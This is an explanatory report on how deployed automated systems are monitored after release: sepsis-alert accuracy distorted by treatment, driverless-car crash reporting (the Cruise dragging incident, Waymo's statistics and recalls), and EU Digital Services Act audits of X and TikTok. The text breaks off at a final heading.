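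A model's accuracy is harder to measure once doctors act on its alerts. Suppose 100 of a hospital's patients would deteriorate without the model. The model raises alerts for 200 patients, including 60 of those 100, and prompt treatment prevents 30 of the 60 from deteriorating.

| | If nobody acted on the alerts | What the hospital records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with an alert | 200 | 200 |
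| Of these, patients who deteriorate | 60 | 30 |
| Patients who deteriorate without an alert | 40 | 40 |
| Precision | 60/200 = 30% | 30/200 = 15% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 60/100 = 60% | 30/70 = 43% |

The model still identifies at-risk patients as well as it did before, but the 30 successes now look like false alarms, so its figures get worse as the alerts help more patients. A manager might respond by scrapping the model, or by retraining it on records that label the rescued patients as low risk. An outsider with the same totals could not tell whether the alerts had helped, because the hospital would have recorded the same numbers if only 70 patients had been going to deteriorate and the alerts had helped nobody.

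In a simulation reported in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) found that when alerts raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, recorded sensitivity was wrong by about 40 per cent of its true value and recorded precision by about 65 per cent.

With sepsis, the error can also go in the other direction. Sepsis-3 counts a patient only if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both for a doubtful case, which is then recorded as sepsis and makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found that sepsis rates had not changed since the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring, but the original model was already producing alerts before then. The definition also omits untreated patients with sepsis,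 a form of the selective labels problem.

### Correcting the record, and the cost

The simplest solution is to run the model silently before anybody relies on it, as Mass General Brigham did. This delays the model's use by some months, and the result gradually goes out of date. Silent testing is much harder later, as Wong and colleagues found when they wanted to test both versions this way but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

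A hospital can instead withhold a random selection of alerts. In the example, if it withholds 20 of the 200, about 6 of those 20 patients should deteriorate, which gives the correct precision of 30 per cent. But about 3 of those 6 would have been fine if the hospital had sent the alert. The estimate is also rough, since 6 in 20 is compatible with a true precision anywhere from 12 to 54 per cent. Withholding 100 alerts would narrow the range to about 21 to 40 per cent, but about 15 patients would deteriorate unnecessarily. Withholding alerts is easier to defend while doctors still doubt that the alerts help than after they have become part of normal care.

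With a staggered introduction, wards or hospitals start using the model at different times, ideally in random order. Those that haven't started show how many patients deteriorate without the alerts. If 100 in 1,000 patients deteriorate on the waiting wards and 70 in 1,000 on the others, the alerts have probably prevented about 30 cases per 1,000 patients. Nobody has to switch off an alert that staff rely on, but some patients wait longer for any benefit. The comparison also ends once every ward has the model, so it can't detect a decline in the benefit three years later.

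Ansari and colleagues propose estimating the prevented cases from ordinary records. If the effect of treatment stays the same, their equations for the example reduce to:

cases prevented = extra patients treated × share of them whom treatment saves

corrected precision = (recorded cases with an alert + cases prevented) / alerts

corrected sensitivity = 1 − cases without an alert / (all recorded cases + cases prevented)

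Suppose doctors treat 120 more patients because of the alerts, and treatment prevents deterioration in a quarter of them, or 30 patients. The corrected precision is then (30 + 30)/200, or 30 per cent, and the corrected sensitivity is 1 − 40/(70 + 30), or 60 per cent.

This method withholds nothing from patients, but it requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works. If the hospital believed that treatment saved 15 per cent of the extra patients instead of 25, it would calculate a precision of 24 per cent and a sensitivity of 55 per cent. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients could make the treatment look harmful. Analysts must adjust for everything that influenced both the doctor's decision and the outcome, but cannot verify that they have. The method worked well in simulations, but it allows only one prediction per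 patient, while Epic's model makes a new one every 15 minutes. It also assumes that doctors respond only to alerts and not to the scores themselves.

### Which hospitals test their models

All of this takes staff and data that many hospitals lack. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises Nong and colleagues' analysis of a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals. About 65 per cent of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias. These figures are self-reported and do not show how thorough the evaluations were or what their results were. Local testing had become more common by the 2024 survey.

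Hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals that bought models. Testing was also more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and those in larger health systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Rural hospitals were less likely to use models at all. Nong worries that poorer hospitals buy models designed for patients quite unlike their own, and a local test would be most useful in those cases.

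Money would not entirely solve the problem, because small hospitals see few sepsis cases. The two smallest rural hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 between them in more than five months. If a hospital with 50 cases found that its model caught 30, the model's true sensitivity could be from about 45 to 74 per cent. Such a hospital needs either several years of data or results from similar hospitals.

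### How the results reach outsiders

Most of what the public knows about Epic's model comes from medical journals. Many of the researchers work for the health systems whose records they analysed, so they are independent of Epic but not of the deployer. Their articles are in effect internal monitoring that a hospital allowed its staff to publish, and a hospital with embarrassing results could keep them private. Journals are also slow, and the four-site study appeared in February 2026, more than three years after Epic released the revised model. By August 2025, Epic was reporting that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version and that more than 100 organisations still used the original.

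Pooling results could help both small hospitals and outsiders, and hospitals can do it without sharing patients' records. In the four-site study, each health system analysed its own data and contributed only the results. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) recommended more data sharing between institutions in comments to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to AMIA's *Washington Download* (2025).

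The association was responding to the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which asked how hospitals and manufacturers measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use and what should trigger a closer look. The agency acknowledged that tests on old data are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a working hospital, but it proposed no new rules. Olympus, a medical device maker, argued that manufacturers could do this monitoring through their existing quality management systems, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. That would be cheaper for manufacturers, but it would not by itself give hospitals or patients any figures on how the devices perform.

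In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This would be risky at present. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

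It is also unclear how far the FDA's work will extend to sepsis models. CITI Program, a training provider, lists sepsis alerts among the software that the agency's guidance treats as a medical device. However, the National Law Review notes that the guidance's 2026 version dropped most of the language that automatically made time-critical software a device, but kept it in at least one place. If a hospital's sepsis model is not legally a device, a programme for monitoring devices may never examine it. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports that even among authorised AI devices, about 76 per cent are for radiology.

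The FDA took its most concrete step on 3 December 2026, when the patient safety organisation ECRI (2026) announced a contract to build a public monitoring tool. ECRI will analyse 12 months of performance data from AI devices in American hospitals, publish the results on dashboards and test some devices itself. These tests could reveal errors that don't appear in hospital records. The dashboards will still depend on how each hospital decides whether a device was right, and a device whose predictions help staff prevent an illness could look worse than one that staff ignore. ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027. If the volunteers are mainly large hospitals that already test their models, the dashboards will be of little use to a rural hospital that has never tested one.

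## Driverless cars and the crash data their operators report

A car crash is easier to establish than a case of sepsis, which depends partly on the definition an analyst applies. A crash usually leaves damage and witnesses, and sometimes a police report. US regulators also require the operators of driverless cars to report crashes, whereas a hospital can keep its test results private. But outsiders still depend on the operator for much of what they know about a crash, and for nearly everything they know about the miles driven without one.

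### What operators record and must report

A driverless car records video from several cameras, along with its own speed, position and braking. It sends some of this to remote staff within seconds, and the operator downloads the rest later.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has collected crash reports under a standing order since 2021. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, took effect in June 2025. It covers any crash on a public road in which the automated system was engaged during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. Operators must report a crash within five days if somebody died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deployed or a vehicle needed towing. They report lesser crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the driverless car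 hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Failing to report fully or truthfully can cost an operator $27,874 a day for each violation.

Earlier versions of the order covered crashes with any damage. A gentle bump from behind by another driver may no longer have to be reported, so a fall in reports after June 2025 would not show that driverless cars had become safer. The order also does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drove, or traffic violations that did not involve a crash.

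When a company finds a safety defect, it must file a recall report, which NHTSA publishes. For driverless cars, the remedy is usually a software update, so a recall need not take any cars off the road.

California adds its own rules, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revised in April 2026. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV had previously learned of driverless cars stranded in traffic only through social media and the news. Companies must now report these cases to the DMV, along with system failures, total miles and all the crashes they report to NHTSA. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open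 Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV can now limit where, when or in what numbers a company's cars operate, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

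Cruise and GM later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what staff had known and what they had told officials. The firm read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, is the main source for the sequence of events.

Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. News reports were blaming Cruise for the whole accident, and staff used this video to show journalists that the Nissan had hit the woman first. A full 45-second recording from nine cameras was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system notified nobody until 6:28, when it had processed the rest of the car's data.

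By then Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, had worked out from other technical data that the car had dragged the woman. He posted his conclusion at 3:45 a.m. in an internal channel with 77 members. Managers discussed it at meetings from 6 a.m., and more than 100 employees had learned of it before Cruise briefed any officials. Cruise had been telling journalists that the car stopped immediately after hitting the woman. Senior managers decided not to correct this, and staff kept repeating it that day.

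| 3 October | Who received the information | What Cruise showed or wrote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9:05 a.m. | San Francisco mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Video that cut out before the car moved again |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV | Disputed: Cruise staff mostly recalled the full video, while DMV officials said it ended at the first stop |
| 1:40 p.m. | NHTSA | Full video file |
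| 2:37 p.m. | NHTSA | Written crash report that omitted the dragging |
| 3:30 p.m. | City police, fire and transport officials | Full video, without interruption |

Cruise planned to play the video at these meetings and wait for questions. A company lawyer preparing for the NHTSA meeting had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", yet nobody mentioned it when the video failed. At the last meeting the connection worked, and city officials noticed the movement at once and asked to see it again up to half a dozen times. The car's own record was therefore clear enough for outsiders to understand if they could watch all of it.

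The dragging became public on 6 October, when Forbes reported it, citing Aaron Peskin, a San Francisco politician. Four days later the DMV asked for complete footage. On 13 October Cruise showed officials a different recording, which left out the cameras with the clearest view, and uploaded the 45-second version only after they objected. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that Cruise had not disclosed the second movement and that the department had learned of it from another government agency.

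Cruise took longer to correct its written reports to NHTSA. The order then in force required an account of what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the first report largely to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging. In the second, on 10 October, it wrote that there were no updates. Cruise added the dragging to its reports on 3 November, at GM's urging, after losing its permits and beginning a recall of 950 vehicles.

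### The commissioned review and the penalties

Quinn Emanuel blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and an adversarial attitude to regulators. It did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them, but it did not interview the regulators, and a forensic examination of Wood's computer did not establish which video the DMV had seen. The report also includes second-hand accounts of an employee expressing relief that the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

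Smith (2024), a legal scholar who studies automated driving, pointed out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that the report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's. The report is still unusually damaging for one that a company paid for, and outsiders would probably never have seen the internal messages without it.

By the time the report came out, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating, according to Smart Cities Dive. Cruise had offered the Public Utilities Commission $75,000 to settle its case and eventually agreed to pay $112,500. Later in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 fine in a criminal case. In that case Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, which is hard to reconcile with the review's more charitable conclusion. Cruise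 never regained its driverless permits in California, and GM closed the taxi service.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is now by far the largest American operator. On its safety web page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and compares its crashes over that distance with the number average human drivers would have had.

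| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Approximate crashes, Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 182 | 1,023 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% |

Waymo includes all the crashes it reports to NHTSA, regardless of fault. For the human benchmark, it uses police records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two cars is a crash for each driver.

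NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. The adjustment is reasonable, but it favours Waymo's comparison. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and the reduction would be 74 per cent.

Waymo also weights the benchmark by where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs, and drive 20 per cent of their miles in the centre. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi company drives 70 per cent of its miles in the centre, the fair benchmark is 4.8. If the company had 1 injury crash per million miles, its rate would be 79 per cent below the benchmark instead of 64 per cent. This weighting improves the comparison but requires the company's record of where its cars went. Waymo cannot make the same adjustment for time of day, because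 the public data on human mileage are annual averages.

The serious-injury figure is more fragile because it rests on about three crashes. Waymo counts a crash in this category only if a police report confirms the injury, and marks the crash as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction from 95 to 90 per cent.

### Miles, routes and software versions

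Outsiders can find many of Waymo's crashes in police files, but only Waymo holds a full record of its miles, its routes and the software each car was running. It publishes total miles for each city and a breakdown by area, so others can repeat the calculation, but it does not divide the results by software release. The 82 per cent figure therefore averages over every version since the service began, and a recent update could have made the cars safer or more dangerous without changing the average much.

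Mileage data help readers interpret crash counts, because a growing fleet can have more crashes even as its crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but that the newspaper's own analysis found the rate per million miles falling.

False mileage is unlikely to explain Waymo's advantage. Its cars would have the same injury rate as the human benchmark only if they had driven about 48 million miles instead of the reported 271 million. Smaller errors, or errors about which streets the cars used, would be much harder to detect.

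The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of the federal reports from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, then judged which of the remaining 736 an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22 per cent qualified, including 64 that involved Waymo's cars with no human driver. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

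This supports Waymo's main claim, but the results varied by city. In San Francisco the reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35 per cent, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, the rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers. Waymo's page gives a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures could be right, because the two analyses count different crashes over different years, but the 82 per cent does not necessarily apply to every kind of crash there.

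IIHS still had to use Waymo's mileage. It could not calculate a rate for any other company, because none of the others published their driverless miles. California's new reporting rule should provide some of the missing mileage, though only for driving within the state.

Insurance claims are another check, because claimants have their own reasons to come forward. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, conducted with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers. The reduction was 90 per cent when the researchers compared Waymo only with people driving newer cars, so modern safety equipment does not explain most of the difference.

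### Redacted crash narratives

NHTSA publishes the crash reports, but a company can ask it to treat three items as confidential business information: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. The company must mark the specific passages and justify the request. Tesla, for example, redacted the narratives in its reports on the first crashes of its Austin robotaxis in 2025.

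Readers of a redacted report can still see the damage, the worst injury alleged and how the car was moving beforehand. They may not learn the order of events or what the car did afterwards. Cruise's omission was in the narrative. If Cruise had also redacted that narrative, NHTSA could still have compared it with the video, but a journalist could not have discovered that anything was missing. When an operator redacts the software version, outsiders cannot check whether crashes became more common after an update.

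### Events too rare to count

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for deaths, explaining that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. A short calculation shows why. If an event happens independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3, so after *n* miles without an event:

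95 per cent upper bound on the rate = 3 / *n*

For 270 million miles, the bound is 3 divided by 270 million, or 1.1 events per 100 million miles. The average US rate of road deaths is about 1.2 per 100 million miles. A company could therefore drive 270 million miles without a death and barely rule out being as dangerous as the average driver. To show its rate was no more than a fifth of the average, it would need about 1.25 billion miles without a death. The comparison is approximate, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads.

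The California State Assembly paper counts two deaths in the crashes that all driverless car companies have reported to NHTSA since 2021. If both had involved Waymo, the upper bound on its death rate would be about 2.3 per 100 million miles. This does not mean that Waymo's cars are likely to be that dangerous. Their low rate of serious injuries suggests that they also kill fewer people, but the deaths alone cannot establish this.

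The bound is much weaker for a new fault. If an update changes how the cars respond to some unusual situation, the miles driven before it are little help in estimating the new version's event rate. After 10 million miles on the new version without an event, the upper bound would be 30 events per 100 million miles.

### School bus cameras in Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In September 2025 a Waymo car drove around one, which prompted a federal investigation. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called the incident an "edge case".

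The school district in Austin had evidence that it was more common. Cameras on its buses film any vehicle that passes illegally, driverless or not. By late November 2025 the district had counted 19 cases involving Waymo's cars since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software to fix the problem. In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The cameras kept recording violations after the recall, and by January 2026 the district's count had passed 20.

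None of this had to appear in the federal crash data, because the cars had not hit anybody. Waymo's safety comparison could not reveal the problem either. The district discovered the problem, and showed that the first fix had failed, because it owned the cameras and did not need anything from Waymo. However, the cameras could not show how often Waymo's cars stopped correctly. To turn the 19 violations into a rate and compare it with that of human drivers, the district would need to know how many stopped buses the cars had met. Waymo could work that out from its logs, at least for the buses that its software recognised.

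### Construction zones and the freeway restriction

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in California in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, then recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. The recall report described more than a dozen such incidents, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that freeway rides resumed in July.

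On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of the attempt spread widely on social media. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then suspended its freeway rides in other states too. It said the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

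The 82 per cent figure counts in Waymo's favour, but it is a weak defence here because it covers only surface streets, and a car that drives past road workers without hitting them adds nothing to a crash count. The DMV was also responding to a fix that had not worked, since the November incidents followed both the recall and an earlier restriction, according to CBS News. Its new powers allowed it to restrict freeway driving and leave the city service running, which it could not do with Cruise in 2023.

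The restriction will stay until Waymo demonstrates that its cars can recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles. Most of the evidence will presumably come from Waymo's own tests. The DMV could check it by using the state's records of lane closures to request the logs of every Waymo car that came near one, then counting how many drove into a closed lane.

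## Risk reports and audits of large platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to study in advance how their services might cause harm, whereas American regulators learn about driverless car crashes after they happen. The platforms must also pay an independent auditor to check their compliance with the Act, and publish the results.

These rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok and X. Both platforms use machine learning in their recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, and in their moderation systems, which look for posts that break the platforms' own rules.

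### What the Act requires

Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires each platform to assess its "systemic risks" every year. These include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security and users' health, especially the health of minors. A platform must also assess any new feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks before launching it. Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

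The platform carries out the assessment itself. X (2024) relied on its safety, engineering, legal and government affairs teams, among others, and on external resources it did not specify.

Under Article 37, an independent auditor examines the platform's compliance every year. If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has a month to write an implementation report, in which it must justify any refusal to follow a recommendation. Article 42 requires the platform to publish the risk report, the audit and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential material from the public versions, but the European Commission and the national regulator receive the full text. Because the platform can wait for the audit before publishing the risk report, the public may see it late. Platforms wrote their first risk reports in 2023 and published them in late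 2024.

Article 40 gives regulators and approved researchers a way to obtain data from the platform directly.

### How an audit works

The audit rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) require an auditor to reach each conclusion with "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence based on sufficient evidence. The rules don't express this level as a percentage. FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, defined reasonable assurance in X's *Independent Audit* (2024) as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee" that is adequate given the likely benefits, which sounds less demanding.

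Before the audit starts, the platform must give the auditor a description of its internal controls, its present and past measurements, and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor bases its criteria on those benchmarks and sets a materiality threshold, the size of error that would affect its conclusion.

Several of the large audit firms follow ISAE 3000, a general standard for checking things other than financial accounts. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard's techniques come from financial auditing. Auditors inspect documents, question staff, watch them work, seek confirmation from third parties and repeat procedures themselves. The Commission's rules require auditors to test the platform's internal controls in every case, but they have to test an algorithm itself only if they have reasonable doubts or consider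 a test necessary.

An auditor checking a moderation system might re-review a random sample of 400 decisions from several million. If 20 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5 per cent, and the true rate probably lies between about 3 and 8 per cent. If the materiality threshold were 6 per cent, the auditor could not rule out a significant problem. A language that accounts for 1 per cent of decisions would supply only about four cases, which would reveal almost nothing about moderation in that language. The rules therefore require auditors to consider particular groups when they choose a sample, and to justify its size. FTI found that X did not break down its accuracy figures by language.

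To check a recommender system, an auditor can change a user's settings and see whether the recommendations change. EY did this for YouTube and concluded that the settings influenced the results. As Solarova and colleagues point out, EY did not report how large the influence was, so a setting with a barely noticeable effect might have passed.

The auditor's conclusion on each obligation is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so it is a poor guide to how well a platform complied. In the second round of audits, 19 of the 21 platforms with published reports received a negative overall opinion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Yet KPMG (2026), which audits TikTok, counted 6 per cent of that round's opinions as negative, apparently because it counted each obligation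 separately.

An auditor that cannot reach reasonable assurance issues a disclaimer of opinion and must explain why. Disclaimers were the main difference between X's two audits.

### X's two auditors

FTI's audit covered the year to August 2024 and gave X a negative opinion overall. FTI found X's measures against systemic risks ineffective and said that X did not measure how well its controls worked. X had completed its first risk assessment late and had not assessed each recommender system separately. X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy leaves some borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had treated this policy purely as a safeguard, and FTI wanted it to consider whether the policy also created risks.

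FTI lacked the evidence to establish whether X handled reports of illegal content promptly and objectively, and X withheld some material that it considered commercially or legally privileged. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), an analysis from the University of Amsterdam, reports that X also told FTI it had assessed its data-related risks separately, but never produced the assessment.

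FTI also relied on X's own figure for the share of users who were minors, about 3 per cent, when it concluded that X did not have to simplify its terms for children. But FTI found that X relied on the age users entered when they signed up, so the true share could be higher. It would have to be many times higher to change FTI's conclusion, but even a modest error would matter for estimating how many children face the risks.

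X refused to carry out the systemic risk recommendations of its auditor, FTI. Albert reports that X cited the Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then hired a different auditor, BDO, for the next audit.

| Obligation | FTI, to August 2024 | BDO, to June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid deceptive design (Article 25) | Insufficient controls | No conclusion |
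| Protect minors (Article 28(1)) | Insufficient controls | Positive, with or without comments |
| Examine how recommender systems and other features affect risks (Article 34(2)) | Not rigorous enough | No conclusion |
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment (Article 34(3)) | Could not confirm that X had kept them | Positive, with or without comments |
| Reduce systemic risks (Article 35) | Measures ineffective | No conclusion |
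| Publish a repository of advertisements (Article 39) | Largely compliant, but hard to search | No conclusion |

BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 obligations. BDO gave X a positive conclusion, with or without comments, on 51. Another 14 concerned situations that had not arisen, so BDO checked only whether X had a suitable process. BDO did not test the remaining 10 because the Commission was investigating them.

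BDO's overall opinion was also negative, but for a different reason. Under the Commission's rules, a negative conclusion means that the auditor is reasonably sure the platform broke an obligation. BDO reached no such conclusion about any of the 75. It gave a negative opinion because of the 10 it had not tested, and said the result would otherwise have been "positive with comments". Anyone comparing only the overall opinions would see no change.

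X may have improved its protection of minors between the two audits, or BDO may have applied an easier standard. BDO states that X was responsible for interpreting the obligations and developing the benchmarks.

X's change of auditor from FTI to BDO also makes it harder to interpret KPMG's finding that audit results improved across the industry, with negative opinions falling from 11 to 6 per cent. KPMG's three categories add up to 100 per cent in both years, which leaves no category for withheld conclusions. If KPMG excluded those, X's figures would have improved simply because BDO declined to judge the areas that FTI had criticised.

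### TikTok's audits and risk reports

TikTok kept KPMG as its auditor for both rounds. In 2024 KPMG gave no conclusion on TikTok's risk assessment, its measures to reduce risks or its general duty to protect minors, because the Commission was investigating them. KPMG also could not establish that TikTok's recommendation settings had worked throughout the year. It wrote that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to the system.

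Solarova and colleagues found that admitting the limits of an audit's evidence could count against the platform. KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it acknowledged such limits, while EY gave YouTube positive ones without publishing an accuracy figure for its claim that YouTube could distinguish minors from adults. The researchers read only the public versions of four audits, so they would have missed any figures EY put in a confidential annex.

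Outsiders could read TikTok's risk reports even without a verdict from KPMG. The 2025 report contains more numbers than the previous one, but few of them show whether a safety measure works. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) quotes TikTok's statement that 2,619,937 users in the EU had filtered out particular hashtags or keywords by March 2025. TikTok also reported removing 20,766 videos over nine months under its suicide and self-harm policy after users reported them. More removals could mean better moderation, more user reports or more harmful videos. To tell which, a reader would need to know how often users saw such videos before and after TikTok made a change.

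TikTok does make such comparisons through A/B tests, in which a company gives a new feature to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. Lawsuits in the United States have made some of TikTok's results public. An expert for the plaintiffs describes tests in which screen-time tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 minutes at weekends.

Documents from the same litigation suggest that TikTok's managers would accept screen-time measures that reduced the time minors and heavy users spent on the app by at most 5 per cent. One internal analysis found that the heaviest-using tenth of 13-to-17-year-olds spent more than 242 minutes a day on the app. A 5 per cent cut from 242 minutes is about 12 minutes, which leaves 3 hours and 50 minutes. TikTok presented its expanded screen-time measures as a key initiative in its 2024 risk report, but its published reports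 in Europe did not disclose the 5 per cent limit.

The plaintiffs chose most of the released documents, many of which are undated or cover only American users, and TikTok has since introduced other tools. The documents are therefore weak evidence about the current risk to European teenagers, but they show that TikTok could measure the effect of a safety feature. The Commission's audit rules require platforms to give auditors their past measurements of compliance, and require auditors to compare risks before and after a safety measure. A test like TikTok's would suit that comparison well, but because of KPMG's disclaimer, the public got no verdict on whether the measures worked.

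ECNL (2026), a European civil liberties group, found that the later risk reports it studied were easier to read but had not meaningfully improved in content. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* reaches a similar conclusion about elections. The lack of improvement was especially serious for TikTok, because the Commission had opened an investigation into its handling of election risks after a Romanian court annulled an election. EFF, a digital rights group, notes that TikTok's risk report had devoted eight pages to elections and civic discourse.

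### Who chooses the auditor and the benchmarks

To protect auditors' independence, the Act requires that an auditor have no conflict of interest, has not sold the platform other services related to the matters it audits, and does not charge a fee that depends on the result, according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. But the platform still chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it the following year. Regular changes of auditor can protect independence, and X's switch does not prove that BDO was biased. Still, other firms will have noticed that the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk lost the client.

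The lack of common benchmarks may matter as much as the fee. The Act bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling if the platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that they are minors. In auditing Facebook and Instagram, EY relied on the age that users had stated, so Meta would comply even if it showed these advertisements to a 14-year-old who claimed to be 19. FTI applied the same provision to X and objected that weak age checks could leave minors seeing advertisements. EY's reading has some legal support, because the Act does not oblige platforms to collect extra personal data to work out who is a minor. But the two auditors measured compliance against different standards, so their results are not comparable.

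Auditors defend their disclaimers by saying that the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. Albert traces this position to guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body to which KPMG, EY, Deloitte and BDO belong. He suspects that auditors also fear legal liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The concern is reasonable, but an auditor could state a conclusion based on its own evidence and explain what might change it. FTI did so while the Commission was investigating X. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) presents FTI's approach as an example of how to do better.

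Platforms complain that the law is too vague. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that the Act mentions addictive design only in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that have no formal legal force, and that the Commission has issued no separate guidance on it. This vagueness is a fair objection to a fine for breaking an undefined rule, but a weaker excuse for leaving measurements out of a risk report. TikTok can publish how many minors use the app after midnight without a legal definition of addiction.

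The European Commission describes audits as one source of information among several. It had also expected their publication to bring "a step-change in the transparency and accountability" of platforms.

### What the Commission did with the evidence

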